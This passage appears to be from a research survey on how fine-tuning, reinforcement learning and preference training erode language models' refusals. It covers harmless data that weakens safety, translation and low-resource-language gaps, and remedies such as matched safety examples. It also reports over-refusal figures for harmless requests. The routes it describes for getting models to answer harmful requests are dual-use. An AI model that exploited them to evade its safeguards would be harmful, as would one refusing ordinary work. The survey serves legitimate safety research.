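This account explains less about ordinary data, because models seldom refuse ordinary requests. The aligned Llama 3.1 8B refused only 2% of the Alpaca requests that He, Xia and Henderson's method had selected, so training on them could overturn almost no refusals. Most of the damage in the 2024 experiments must have another cause. The same examples had only modest effects on the newer models that Wang, Hu and colleagues tested, with average scores of 1.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.04 for Qwen3-4B.

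### Whether the model still represents the harm

Cao and colleagues asked what changes inside a model when its refusals weaken. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, as the forgetting explanation would suggest, or it may still distinguish them but the distinction leads to a refusal less often. The compliance rate is the same in both cases, so measuring it cannot show which change occurred.

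Cao and colleagues used linear probes. A probe takes the numbers that a model computes at some point in the text, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up to give a score. They chose the weights so that, in the aligned model, harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low, and then applied the same probes to all 138 fine-tuned versions. Keeping the weights fixed matters because, if fine-tuning had moved the information about harmfulness to different numbers, a refitted probe might still pick it up and so hide the change.

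They took readings at two places: the end of the user's request, and the last position before the model begins its answer. To measure how well a probe separates the requests, they used

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score} - \text{mean harmless score}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

and divided the result for each fine-tuned model by the result for its aligned original. A value of 1 means that the separation is unchanged.

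The value at the end of the request stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tuned model. The probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.8% of the time. This held even for a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

Just before the answer, however, the typical gap between the two average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. That leaves roughly 0.53 ÷ 1.30 = 0.41 of the original separation, close to the median of 0.38 that Cao and colleagues report. Models that had kept their refusals retained 0.87 of the separation. Across all 138 models, those whose compliance had risen more retained less separation (a rank correlation of −0.87).

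Harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. Cao and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's representation of harm in place but makes the model refuse less.

That is evidence against forgetting, at least if forgetting means losing a distinction. It fits reasonably well with Wang, Hu and colleagues' account, because a model that has learned to answer where it used to refuse should differ most when it starts an answer. However, neither paper tested the other's idea.

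A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusals. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes may have partly detected differences in style. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate to begin with, and the models with weakened refusals retained 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request instead of all of it. They still retained much less, 0.46, before the answer.

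If the result holds, a monitor that reads the model's internal state at the end of the request should keep working after a customer fine-tunes the model, even when the model's refusals no longer work.

### Compliance is not quality

These experiments show that harmless data can make a model more willing to attempt harmful tasks, but they provide little evidence of how well it does them. Qi and colleagues describe their assessment of harm as "somewhat conceptual", because it checks for prohibited content without judging how realistic or practical that content is.

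Counting responses that contain no refusal phrase can overstate how harmful a model has become. After training on the Alpaca examples with the closest representations, 94.6% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses contained no standard refusal phrase, but only 71.0% received the top harmfulness rating, which required explicit, helpful information. The gap is wider in *Safety Offset Learning*. After training on 1,000 of the specially built examples, 94% of one model's responses had no refusal phrase, but their average harmfulness was 2.47 out of 5, so many of them must have been vague, partial or useless.

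Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers worse. Qi and colleagues found that training for longer on Alpaca did not always raise the harmfulness rate further. They think the model overfitted the training data and became worse at answering harmful requests too. But they also report that their fine-tuned models could still write high-quality harmful answers and remained capable at ordinary tasks.

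The rise in compliance matters even if ability doesn't change, because a model that writes a mediocre fraudulent email is more useful to a fraudster than one that refuses. When Llama's compliance rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, its effective dangerous capability, as Dombrowski and colleagues define it, would have grown about fiftyfold with no gain in knowledge. That multiple is very rough, since the 0.3% figure rests on a single answer.

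### How often this happens by accident

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, argue that ordinary users are unlikely to weaken a model's refusals by accident if they train it on a specific task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven datasets with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions, sentence completion and school mathematics. With the usual prompts for each dataset, the fine-tuned models complied with none of the requests in one set of harmful instructions. On a second set, the original model gave harmful responses 19% of the time, and every fine-tuned version did so less often. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on one of the datasets, complied with 0.19% of harmful requests.

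Cao and colleagues' results substantially support this argument. Across the seven models in their main experiment, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, training on Dolly in 18 of 21, and training on a collection of programming instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

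Other researchers have found more exceptions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found higher harmful compliance in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, on code, and on judging the sentiment of film reviews. He, Xia and Henderson's 41.0% came from training Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, while Eiras and colleagues report 0% for the same model and dataset.

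It is hard to say which figure is more typical. Eiras and colleagues used all 7,473 problems, while He, Xia and Henderson used 100 of them, and the two teams also trained and graded their models differently. The 41.0% is an average of five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

Findings on Alpaca itself also conflict. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary Alpaca data left Llama 3.1 8B almost as safe as before, while Cao and colleagues found that Alpaca and the other instruction datasets raised the same model's compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the dataset, which may explain part of the difference, and the two studies also trained the model differently. Because published results conflict, a company that wants to know whether its own data is safe would have to test the model after training.

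The reassuring result from Eiras and colleagues therefore applies to a hospital that trains a model to pick the right answer from four options, but not to a business that trains a chatbot on thousands of open-ended conversations, which resemble Alpaca and Dolly much more than a multiple-choice test. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor and trusts it to keep refusing what it originally refused. The school intends no harm, and it may not notice that the refusals have weakened until a student asks for something the original model would have refused.

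### Safety examples in the format of the task

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data, as Bianchi and colleagues did for base models, but this works only partly for models that are already aligned. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to Alpaca, the rate was still 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. They did not find this surprising, since OpenAI had originally aligned the model with reinforcement learning, and training on a few hundred example refusals may be a poor substitute.

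*SafeMERGE* (2025) also found that the benefit of adding safety examples levels off. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of safety examples mixed with mathematics data from 100 to 1,000 lowered a harmfulness score from 17.8 to 13.7, but raising it to 2,500 lowered the score only to 12.5. The model's mathematics performance did not suffer.

Eiras and colleagues think ordinary safety examples fail partly because they look so different from the rest of the data. If every training example is a question with two possible endings and every refusal is a reply to a plain instruction, the model may learn one behaviour for each format and answer harmful requests written in the format of the task. They propose having another language model rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the user's data, so that the model also sees refusals of harmful questions with two possible endings.

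The researchers tested this mainly on datasets they had altered to weaken refusals but still look harmless. The table gives GPT-3.5's harmful compliance rates after training on three altered versions of PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Where they added safety examples, they used a mixing rate of 10%.

| Safety examples added | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.96% | 29.42% | 28.27% |
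| Ordinary format | 23.85% | 0.00% | 12.12% |
| Format of the task | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In most of the tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, making matched examples 1% of the data kept compliance with harmful requests below 5%. In the hardest case, compliance stayed above 40% even when ordinary examples made up half the data.

Matched safety examples seem to have modest drawbacks. On the unaltered version of PIQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 89.07% with them and 86.89% with no safety examples. They lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's task performance slightly. On a test designed to provoke refusals of harmless requests, they led to more refusals than other safety examples did, but fewer than the original model's 78%. Rewriting the safety data for each new dataset also costs money, and a determined user might design data that makes the rewriting go wrong.

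The larger gap is that Eiras and colleagues tested the remedy on task data that had done almost no damage when unaltered, so the matched examples had little to repair. The accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found came from open-ended collections such as Alpaca, which have no single format to copy. Eiras and colleagues did not test their method on those collections.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that the more the safety data overlaps with the task data, the better the balance between safety and ability.

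Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) report what seems to be evidence against this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They aligned the base version of Llama 2 7B themselves, using safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the data a customer would later use, and concluded that similarity made the refusals more fragile. With 5,000 safety examples, models later trained on Alpaca gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time if the safety examples resembled Alpaca and 39.7% if they did not.

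Both findings could be right, because Hsiung and colleagues varied the original safety training, while Eiras and colleagues added safety examples during the later fine-tuning. But the effect Hsiung and colleagues found is small and uneven. With 1,000 safety examples, the rates were 48.3% for similar ones and 45.3% for dissimilar ones, while a random selection, which should have fallen in between, gave 56.3%. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity, since using all of the roughly 7,700 examples lowered the rate to 32.3%.

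A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could add matched safety examples to every customer's data without asking. If a model's weights are open, whoever fine-tunes it decides whether to include them.

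## Safety after further training for helpfulness

Training on harmless example answers can weaken an aligned model's refusals. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which gives the model no answer to copy, and preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how these methods affect safety. One found more harmful answers after reinforcement learning that included harmless instructions, while the other found that the effects of safety training mostly lasted through later preference training for helpfulness.

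### How rewards and preferences change a model

Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn a high reward more probable, and developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive the ideal result of such training. In slightly simplified form, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

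Here $r(y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ allows bigger changes.

Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time and otherwise answers it. If an answer has a reward of 1, a refusal has a reward of 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the answer's weight grows from 0.2 to about 0.54 while the refusal's stays at 0.8, so the model refuses only about 60% of the time. If both have the same reward, it still refuses 80% of the time. Cho and colleagues prove more generally that average safety stays the same if reward and safety are statistically independent.

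The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so rewarding its answer to one prompt can change its answer to another. Experiments are therefore better evidence. Across five sets of harmful requests, Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average. In two models that other developers had tuned on worked solutions, the rate was 24.8 points higher than in the model they started from.

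The average is a little too reassuring. On the largest of the five sets, the rate of harmful answers fell only in models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time before this training. In an aligned model with 32 billion parameters, the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

Preference training often uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate scoring model. Each training example has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and training increases the margin

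$$\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y^+)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y^-)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^-)}\right]$$

Developers can train for helpfulness and safety together, because the preferred answer in a preference pair may be a more helpful email or a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a single stage of DPO with over 100,000 such pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety.

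### Fifty harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues warned that training with undesirable prompts or scoring could lead models to comply with harmful requests. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports more harmful answers even when the training prompts are harmless.

Researchers have studied a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need to be given the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Attempts that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If 40 of the 64 attempts at a mathematics problem end in 12, those 40 get the reward even if the true answer is 15.

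The researchers trained five small aligned models on competition mathematics, then repeated the training with 50 ordinary instructions from the UltraFeedback collection added to the problems. Another model judged the answers to a separate set of prompts designed to get past refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training.

| Model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and 50 instructions |
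|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27, 24 | 27, 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22, 21 | 22, 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9, 7 | 9, 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5, 4 | 4, 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |

Training on mathematics alone hardly changed the rate, which agrees with Cho and colleagues' average result. With the 50 instructions, the rate rose in all five models, and by more than 10 points in three. Khattar and colleagues think the training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them comply with more requests of every kind.

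One problem with that explanation is that the method treats the last token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) of each answer as its "final answer". This makes sense for a problem whose answer ends in a number, but if the instruction is to write a welcoming email, the method rewards emails that end the same way as most of the others, whether or not they are good. The researchers also did not measure instruction following, so it is unclear whether it improved.

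General deterioration of the models may explain some of the increase in harmful answers, but not all of it. Llama 3.2 3B solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems before training and 31.5% after training on mathematics alone, but only 16.9% after training with the added instructions. Training that makes a model worse at mathematics could plausibly make it worse at refusing harmful requests too. But the smallest Qwen model scored almost the same in mathematics with the instructions as without them (14.4% and 14.8%), and its rate of harmful answers still rose by 11 points.

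A third possibility is that the training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. When the researchers added harmful prompts from the test collection instead of harmless instructions, harmful answers became less common in four of the five models, which had mostly refused such prompts. Aligned models presumably answer nearly all ordinary instructions, so adding those could strengthen the habit of answering without improving the answers.

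The training was also unusually repetitive. There were about 60% as many instructions (50) as mathematics problems, and over 350 steps of eight prompts each, the model would have seen every prompt about 20 times. There was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its absence can't explain the increase by itself, since training on mathematics alone barely changed the rate in the main test. The increases of two and three points may be due to chance. On another set of harmful prompts, training on mathematics alone lowered Llama 3.2 3B's rate from 35% to 5%, and the researchers do not explain why.

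### Agents trained for safety first

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies language models acting as agents, which use tools to complete tasks in several steps. It tests them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Another model grades each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

Most of the requests are legitimate, so the danger is mainly in how the agent carries them out. One task is to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin, but the request doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record, scoring 3 for helpfulness but only 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

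The four released models chosen for training already scored badly on safety, with average grades between 0.90 and 1.74. Plaut had expected the released models to behave safely until helpfulness training made them less safe. Because these four did not, Plaut gave them safety training before helpfulness training.

Twenty-seven models attempted every task, and two of them also graded all the attempts. To make the training pairs, Plaut matched attempts at the same task whose grades differed by at least 2 points. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, using a different model to grade the test from the one whose grades were used in training.

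Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived with the formula

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where each $S$ is the safety grade after that training. With invented grades of 2.5 after safety training only, 1.5 after helpfulness training only and 2.34 after both, persistence is 0.84 ÷ 1.0, or 84%. The real average was also 84%, both with $\beta$ at 0.05 and with $\beta$ at 0.1. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

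When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all the effect of the earlier helpfulness training, leaving 11% of it at the lower $\beta$ and 4% at the higher one. In both orders, the agents ended up closer to those with safety training alone.

Plaut also found that, across all the trained models, those that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$).

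Safety can persist despite this trade-off. The slope of the line is how much safety a model loses for each point of helpfulness it gains, so the total loss depends on how far along the line the second round of training moves the model. In Plaut's experiments, the agents lost little safety after helpfulness training, but they also gained little helpfulness and remained much less helpful than agents trained only for helpfulness.

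Plaut therefore considers another explanation, that the helpfulness training was "globally ineffective". Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out. A shortage of data is unlikely to have made the training ineffective, because there were nearly as many helpfulness pairs as safety pairs. The penalty was also the same in both rounds. But the original models' helpfulness grades averaged between 1.81 and 2.69, so they had less room to improve on helpfulness than on safety.

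Preference training can also appear to succeed without changing a model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes three attempts to use DPO to make the model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the margin reached 1.0 and the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, yet its behaviour stayed the same. This can happen because the margin measures relative change. If a refusal's probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the margin is about 1.15, but the model still almost never refuses. Something similar could have happened in Plaut's second round if safety training had made risky but helpful actions very improbable.

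A better test would be to continue the helpfulness training until the agents were as helpful as those trained only for helpfulness, and then compare their safety. If the trade-off held, the agents would have lost much of their safety by then.

The trade-off may be avoidable. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts can earn 3 on both scales, and GPT-5.1 averaged above 2 on both. Training on the average of the two grades did not teach Plaut's models to do this, but that training used only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the grader. Training for either goal alone used more than 10,000.

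### Why the two studies differ

| | Khattar and colleagues | Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Five aligned chat models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Four aligned chat models, 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Earlier safety training | The developers' own | The developers' own, then new training on ToolEmu |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between answers | Preference training on helpfulness grades |
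| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | None | Yes |
| Setting | Single answers in a chat | Tasks with several steps and simulated tools |
| Measure of harm | Share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer | Risk of the agent's actions, mostly on legitimate requests |

The most important difference between Plaut's study and the research on chat models is probably how they measure harm. An agent that learns to check a patient's dose has learned to do a task carefully, and further training for helpfulness need not undo that. One of Plaut's tasks asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be the least safe response. Plaut's result is therefore weak evidence that models would keep refusing harmful requests after such training, and Plaut presents it as adding to that research, not contradicting it.

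The two studies also differed in their safety training. Plaut's agents had just learned safety from the same kind of tasks and grades that the helpfulness training then used. Khattar and colleagues' models relied on their developers' earlier training, which may have had little in common with UltraFeedback's instructions. This is a plausible reason for the different results, because Eiras and colleagues found that safety examples work better when they match the format of the later training data. Neither Plaut nor Khattar and colleagues tested this explanation.

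The penalty and model size may also matter. The only model in Khattar and colleagues' study as large as Plaut's was Llama 3 8B, and its rate of harmful answers rose by just 2 percentage points.

The results are also more similar than the two papers' titles suggest. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest increase in harmful answers, avoided giving them on 96% of the prompts before training and 80% afterwards, so it kept about 83% of its safe answers. Plaut's 84% was calculated differently, but one could fairly describe either result as safety mostly surviving or as safety getting worse.

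### Instruction following and harmful answers at the same stages

Neither study measured how well the models followed instructions. Some developers and outside researchers have measured both instruction following and safety at successive stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, gives these scores for the 32-billion-parameter version. IFEval and IFBench test instruction following, and higher scores are better on every test.

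| Stage | IFEval | IFBench | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| After tuning on worked answers | 87.7 | 29.7 | 92.1 |
| After preference training | 87.3 | 36.3 | 88.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 39.7 | 89.5 |

Preference training improved the IFBench score and lowered safety, as one would expect if the two conflict. Reinforcement learning then improved both. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version also became less safe after preference training. Its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate rose from 4.8% after tuning on worked answers to 9.8% at the end of training.

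Preference training may still have made the large model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that examples of compliance with harmless requests made the model more likely to comply with harmful ones before preference training, but not afterwards.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested three models twice, first after their developers had tuned them on example answers and then in their released versions. AyaRT and WildGuard measure harmful answers in several languages, and OR-Bench measures refusals of harmless requests, so lower scores are better on all three. Each table cell gives the earlier version's score, then the released version's.

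| Model | IFEval | AyaRT (%) | WildGuard (%) | OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.0, 70.4 | 1.7, 0.7 | 11.0, 10.5 | 81.7, 82.6 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 75.0, 85.8 | 1.5, 0.5 | 5.7, 2.7 | 3.6, 83.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 76.5, 82.6 | 6.8, 2.1 | 5.6, 15.1 | 10.1, 52.5 |

Instruction following improved in all three models. Harmful answers became rarer on AyaRT in all three and on WildGuard in two, but Olmo 3's rate on WildGuard nearly tripled. The conclusion could therefore depend on which safety test is used. Two of the models also refused far more harmless requests on OR-Bench, so part of their improvement on AyaRT may come from refusing more requests of all kinds. The WildGuard figure for the earlier Apertus v1.5 is less reliable than the others because the researchers could not score 10% to 35% of its replies.

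Neuwinger and colleagues also ran their own preference training on models, using 58,272 pairs. About 91% of the pairs favoured a helpful answer to a harmless request, and the rest favoured refusing a harmful one. In a version of Apertus they had tuned from the base model, this training lowered the share of harmful answers on AyaRT from 1.4% to 0.1%, while the IFEval score hardly changed (67.8 to 66.9). Preference training that mostly rewards answering can evidently reduce harmful compliance if it includes some refusals. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 12.7% to 5.5% on the researchers' own multilingual test but rose from 15.0% to 23.7% on OR-Bench.

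These comparisons don't isolate the effect of helpfulness training, because the researchers' pairs included refusals and the developers' later stages may have included safety data. Versions of Olmo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without any worked answers, come closer to isolating it. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's rate of unsafe answers was 39.0%. The rate was 55.7% for the version trained on general tasks, 35.1% for the one trained on mathematics and 10.3% for the one trained on instruction following.

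The version trained on instruction following was the safest of the five that the researchers tested. This is evidence against the idea that better instruction following makes models comply with more harmful requests, but it is not conclusive, because the versions had different training data as well as different rewards. A model may also give few unsafe answers without refusing, if it has learned to satisfy the form of an instruction, such as a required length or layout, but gives little useful content.

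## Whether refusals carry over to new tasks and languages

Instruction tuning on one set of tasks improves a model at many others. Refusal training has to generalise too, because no developer can write a refusal for every harmful request. If refusals generalise less widely than skills, a model will be able to do some harmful tasks that it has not learned to refuse. For instance, it might refuse to write a hateful message but agree to translate one.

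The cause is more likely the training data than the gradient formula, since a training step on a refusal should make refusals of similar requests more likely. Translation examples train a model to translate whatever text it receives, and probably very few end in a refusal. Refusal examples tend to come from a narrow range of requests. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) reports that most safety datasets cover only requests to write text. Refusal examples are also mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

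### Translation, classification and code

Jan and colleagues gave three aligned models 205 harmful prompts, about 50 each for writing text, writing code, translation and classification. GPT-4o labeled each response as an answer or a refusal, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators more than 92% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task and repeated the test. The table shows how often the models complied with the harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning on ordinary computer code.

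| Model | Writing text | Writing code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 12.0% | 91.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned on code | 0% | 48.0% | 95.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, tuned on code | 0% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 39.2% | 29.4% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on code | 4.0% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.9% |

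All three models refused every request to write harmful text, and they still refused nearly all of them after fine-tuning on any of the four tasks. Testing only these requests would have made the fine-tuning look harmless. A model can stop refusing in one kind of task while still refusing in another, so Eiras and colleagues' results on task-specific data look a little less reassuring.

Fine-tuning on code weakened refusals the most overall, but fine-tuning on other data also weakened them on unrelated tasks. Training GPT-4o mini on French-to-English translation raised its compliance with harmful classification requests from 51.8% to 91.1%. Fine-tuning sometimes lowered compliance instead. The same translation data reduced GPT-4o mini's compliance with harmful code requests from 12% to 6%, though the difference was only three prompts.

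The high rates for translation and classification may exaggerate the problem. Many of those prompts seem to have come from two research collections of hateful and stereotyped statements, which a content moderator could have good reason to want translated or labelled, but the judge recorded only whether the model answered. Requests for malicious code are less ambiguous, and Llama complied with 39.2% of them before anyone had fine-tuned it.

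Existing guard models, which screen requests and answers separately from the main model, worked well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Meta's guard model cut Llama's compliance with code requests from 39.2% to 5.9%, but cut its compliance with classification requests only from 80.4% to 65.5%. OpenAI's moderation tool cut GPT-4o mini's compliance with translation requests from 91.8% to 28.6% but barely changed its compliance with classification requests.

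The researchers also added 200 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, all about writing text, to each set of 1,000 harmless examples. The results were mixed, although the researchers conclude that such data lacks robustness across tasks. In the Llama model tuned on summarisation, the safety examples transferred well to tasks they didn't contain, lowering compliance from 43.1% to 2% for translation and from 69.1% to 9.1% for classification. But in the Llama model tuned on translation, compliance for translation stayed at 98%.

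Safety examples that covered all four tasks worked better. With the same proportion of these examples, GPT-4o mini's translation rate was at most 8.2%, whichever task it had been tuned on, and the 98% rate in Llama fell to 35%. Most models answered almost as many harmless requests as before, but two versions of Gemini answered about 12 percentage points fewer.

### Harmful documents in ordinary tasks

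A harmful request can also consist of a harmless instruction and a harmful document, such as a request to summarise a manual for committing a crime. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to teach LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B to refuse such requests. They mixed between 10 and 2,000 refusals with 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Each refusal was a response to a request to summarise a harmful document, translate it, judge its sentiment, correct its capitalisation or predict its next sentence.

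To measure transfer, models were trained on refusals for one task and tested on the other four. With 10 refusals, the models still processed at least 93% of the harmful documents. With 500 refusals for summarisation, Llama 2 processed 38.0% of the harmful documents in the other four tasks. With 500 refusals for any other task, it processed between 54.3% (translation) and 62.3%. Refusals therefore carried over to tasks not covered in training, but the model still processed a large share of the harmful documents.

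Fu and colleagues conclude that developers should protect summarisation first, because refusals trained on it transferred best to other tasks in both models. In Llama 2, summarisation transferred best at every amount of data from 100 refusals upwards, but in LLaMA it did so only with 2,000 refusals. With 500, it transferred worst of the five tasks.

LLaMA also became much less useful. With 500 refusals, it rejected about 30% of harmless documents from a safety-related collection and about 80% of ordinary news articles, though the losses were smaller for summarisation. The next table compares 500 refusals for the tested task alone with 500 spread over all five tasks.

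| Model and refusals | Harmful documents processed (capital letters) | Harmless documents summarised | News articles summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, one task | 74% | 92% | 82% |
| LLaMA 7B, five tasks | 20% | 83% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B, one task | 75% | 93% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B, five tasks | 30% | 87% | 96% |

Spreading the refusal examples over five tasks made both models much safer when correcting capitalisation, the hardest task to make safe. Llama 2 remained almost as useful, but LLaMA stopped summarising most news articles.

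Oddly, LLaMA rejected news articles more often than documents from a safety-related collection. Length may explain this. The harmful documents averaged about 700 tokens and Alpaca's instructions are mostly short, so a model could fit the training data fairly well by refusing to process anything long. If so, adding long harmless documents to the training data might have avoided much of the loss, but the researchers did not try this.

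### Skill in languages absent from the tuning data

Translation provides a second test, since it changes a request's wording but not its meaning. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, showed that skills can carry over between languages. They took BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters pretrained on 46 languages, and tuned it on English tasks only. Its average score on unseen sentence-completion tasks in other languages rose by more than half, from roughly the level of guessing.

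They then tuned models on tasks in all 46 languages and tested them in languages that neither stage of training had deliberately included. Scores rose in these languages too. BLOOM's original data still contained small amounts of them, because web text is hard to sort perfectly. Thai made up about 0.006% of a sample of that data, which would amount to about 20 million tokens in the full dataset.

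The tests mostly required the model to choose between given answers, and the researchers counted the answer it gave the highest probability. Good results on such tests don't show that a model can write a persuasive email in Thai. As with FLAN, much of the gain may also have come from making existing ability easier to use. Still, a developer who tunes a model only in English should expect it to become more useful in other languages, and these results give no reason to think the improvement is limited to harmless tasks.

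### Refusals in less-used languages

Refusals carry over less reliably. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave the same harmful requests to three aligned models in 23 languages, which they grouped by how common each language is on the web. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the requests in the most common languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least common, which included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. The models differed widely in the last group, where Gemma 2 9B refused 70.3% and Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8%.

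Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found an even wider range for a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian may have a lower rate than the other three low-resource languages because it is close to Russian, which is far better represented in training data. The number of speakers does not explain the differences, since Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian.

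The models seem to detect much of the harm in requests written in uncommon languages. Aziz and colleagues used a probe much like Cao and colleagues', built only from common languages. In the least common languages, it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, usually with more than 85% accuracy. But the harmful requests scored lower than they did in common languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. This resembles what Cao and colleagues found after benign fine-tuning.

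Aziz and colleagues also tested a fix that doesn't require retraining the model. They adjusted the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, then strengthened the internal signal whenever a request passed the threshold. In the least common languages, this widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

### When poor answers look like refusals

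A model that does not refuse in Tajik may still not be much help. Ivanova counted every response that was not a refusal as compliance, so a garbled reply would count. Counting only harmful answers would lead to the opposite mistake, because a failed attempt to help would be recorded as safe behaviour. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested models in ten African languages and often found what they call incidental non-assistance, where a model fails to help because its reply is incomplete or barely makes sense.

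Azime and colleagues therefore used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to score safety and language quality separately, each from 0 to 100. Each table cell shows the English score, then the average for the African languages.

| Model | Handling of safety and risk | Language quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8, 96.7 | 99.0, 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8, 82.7 | 93.3, 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5, 68.5 | 73.5, 46.8 |
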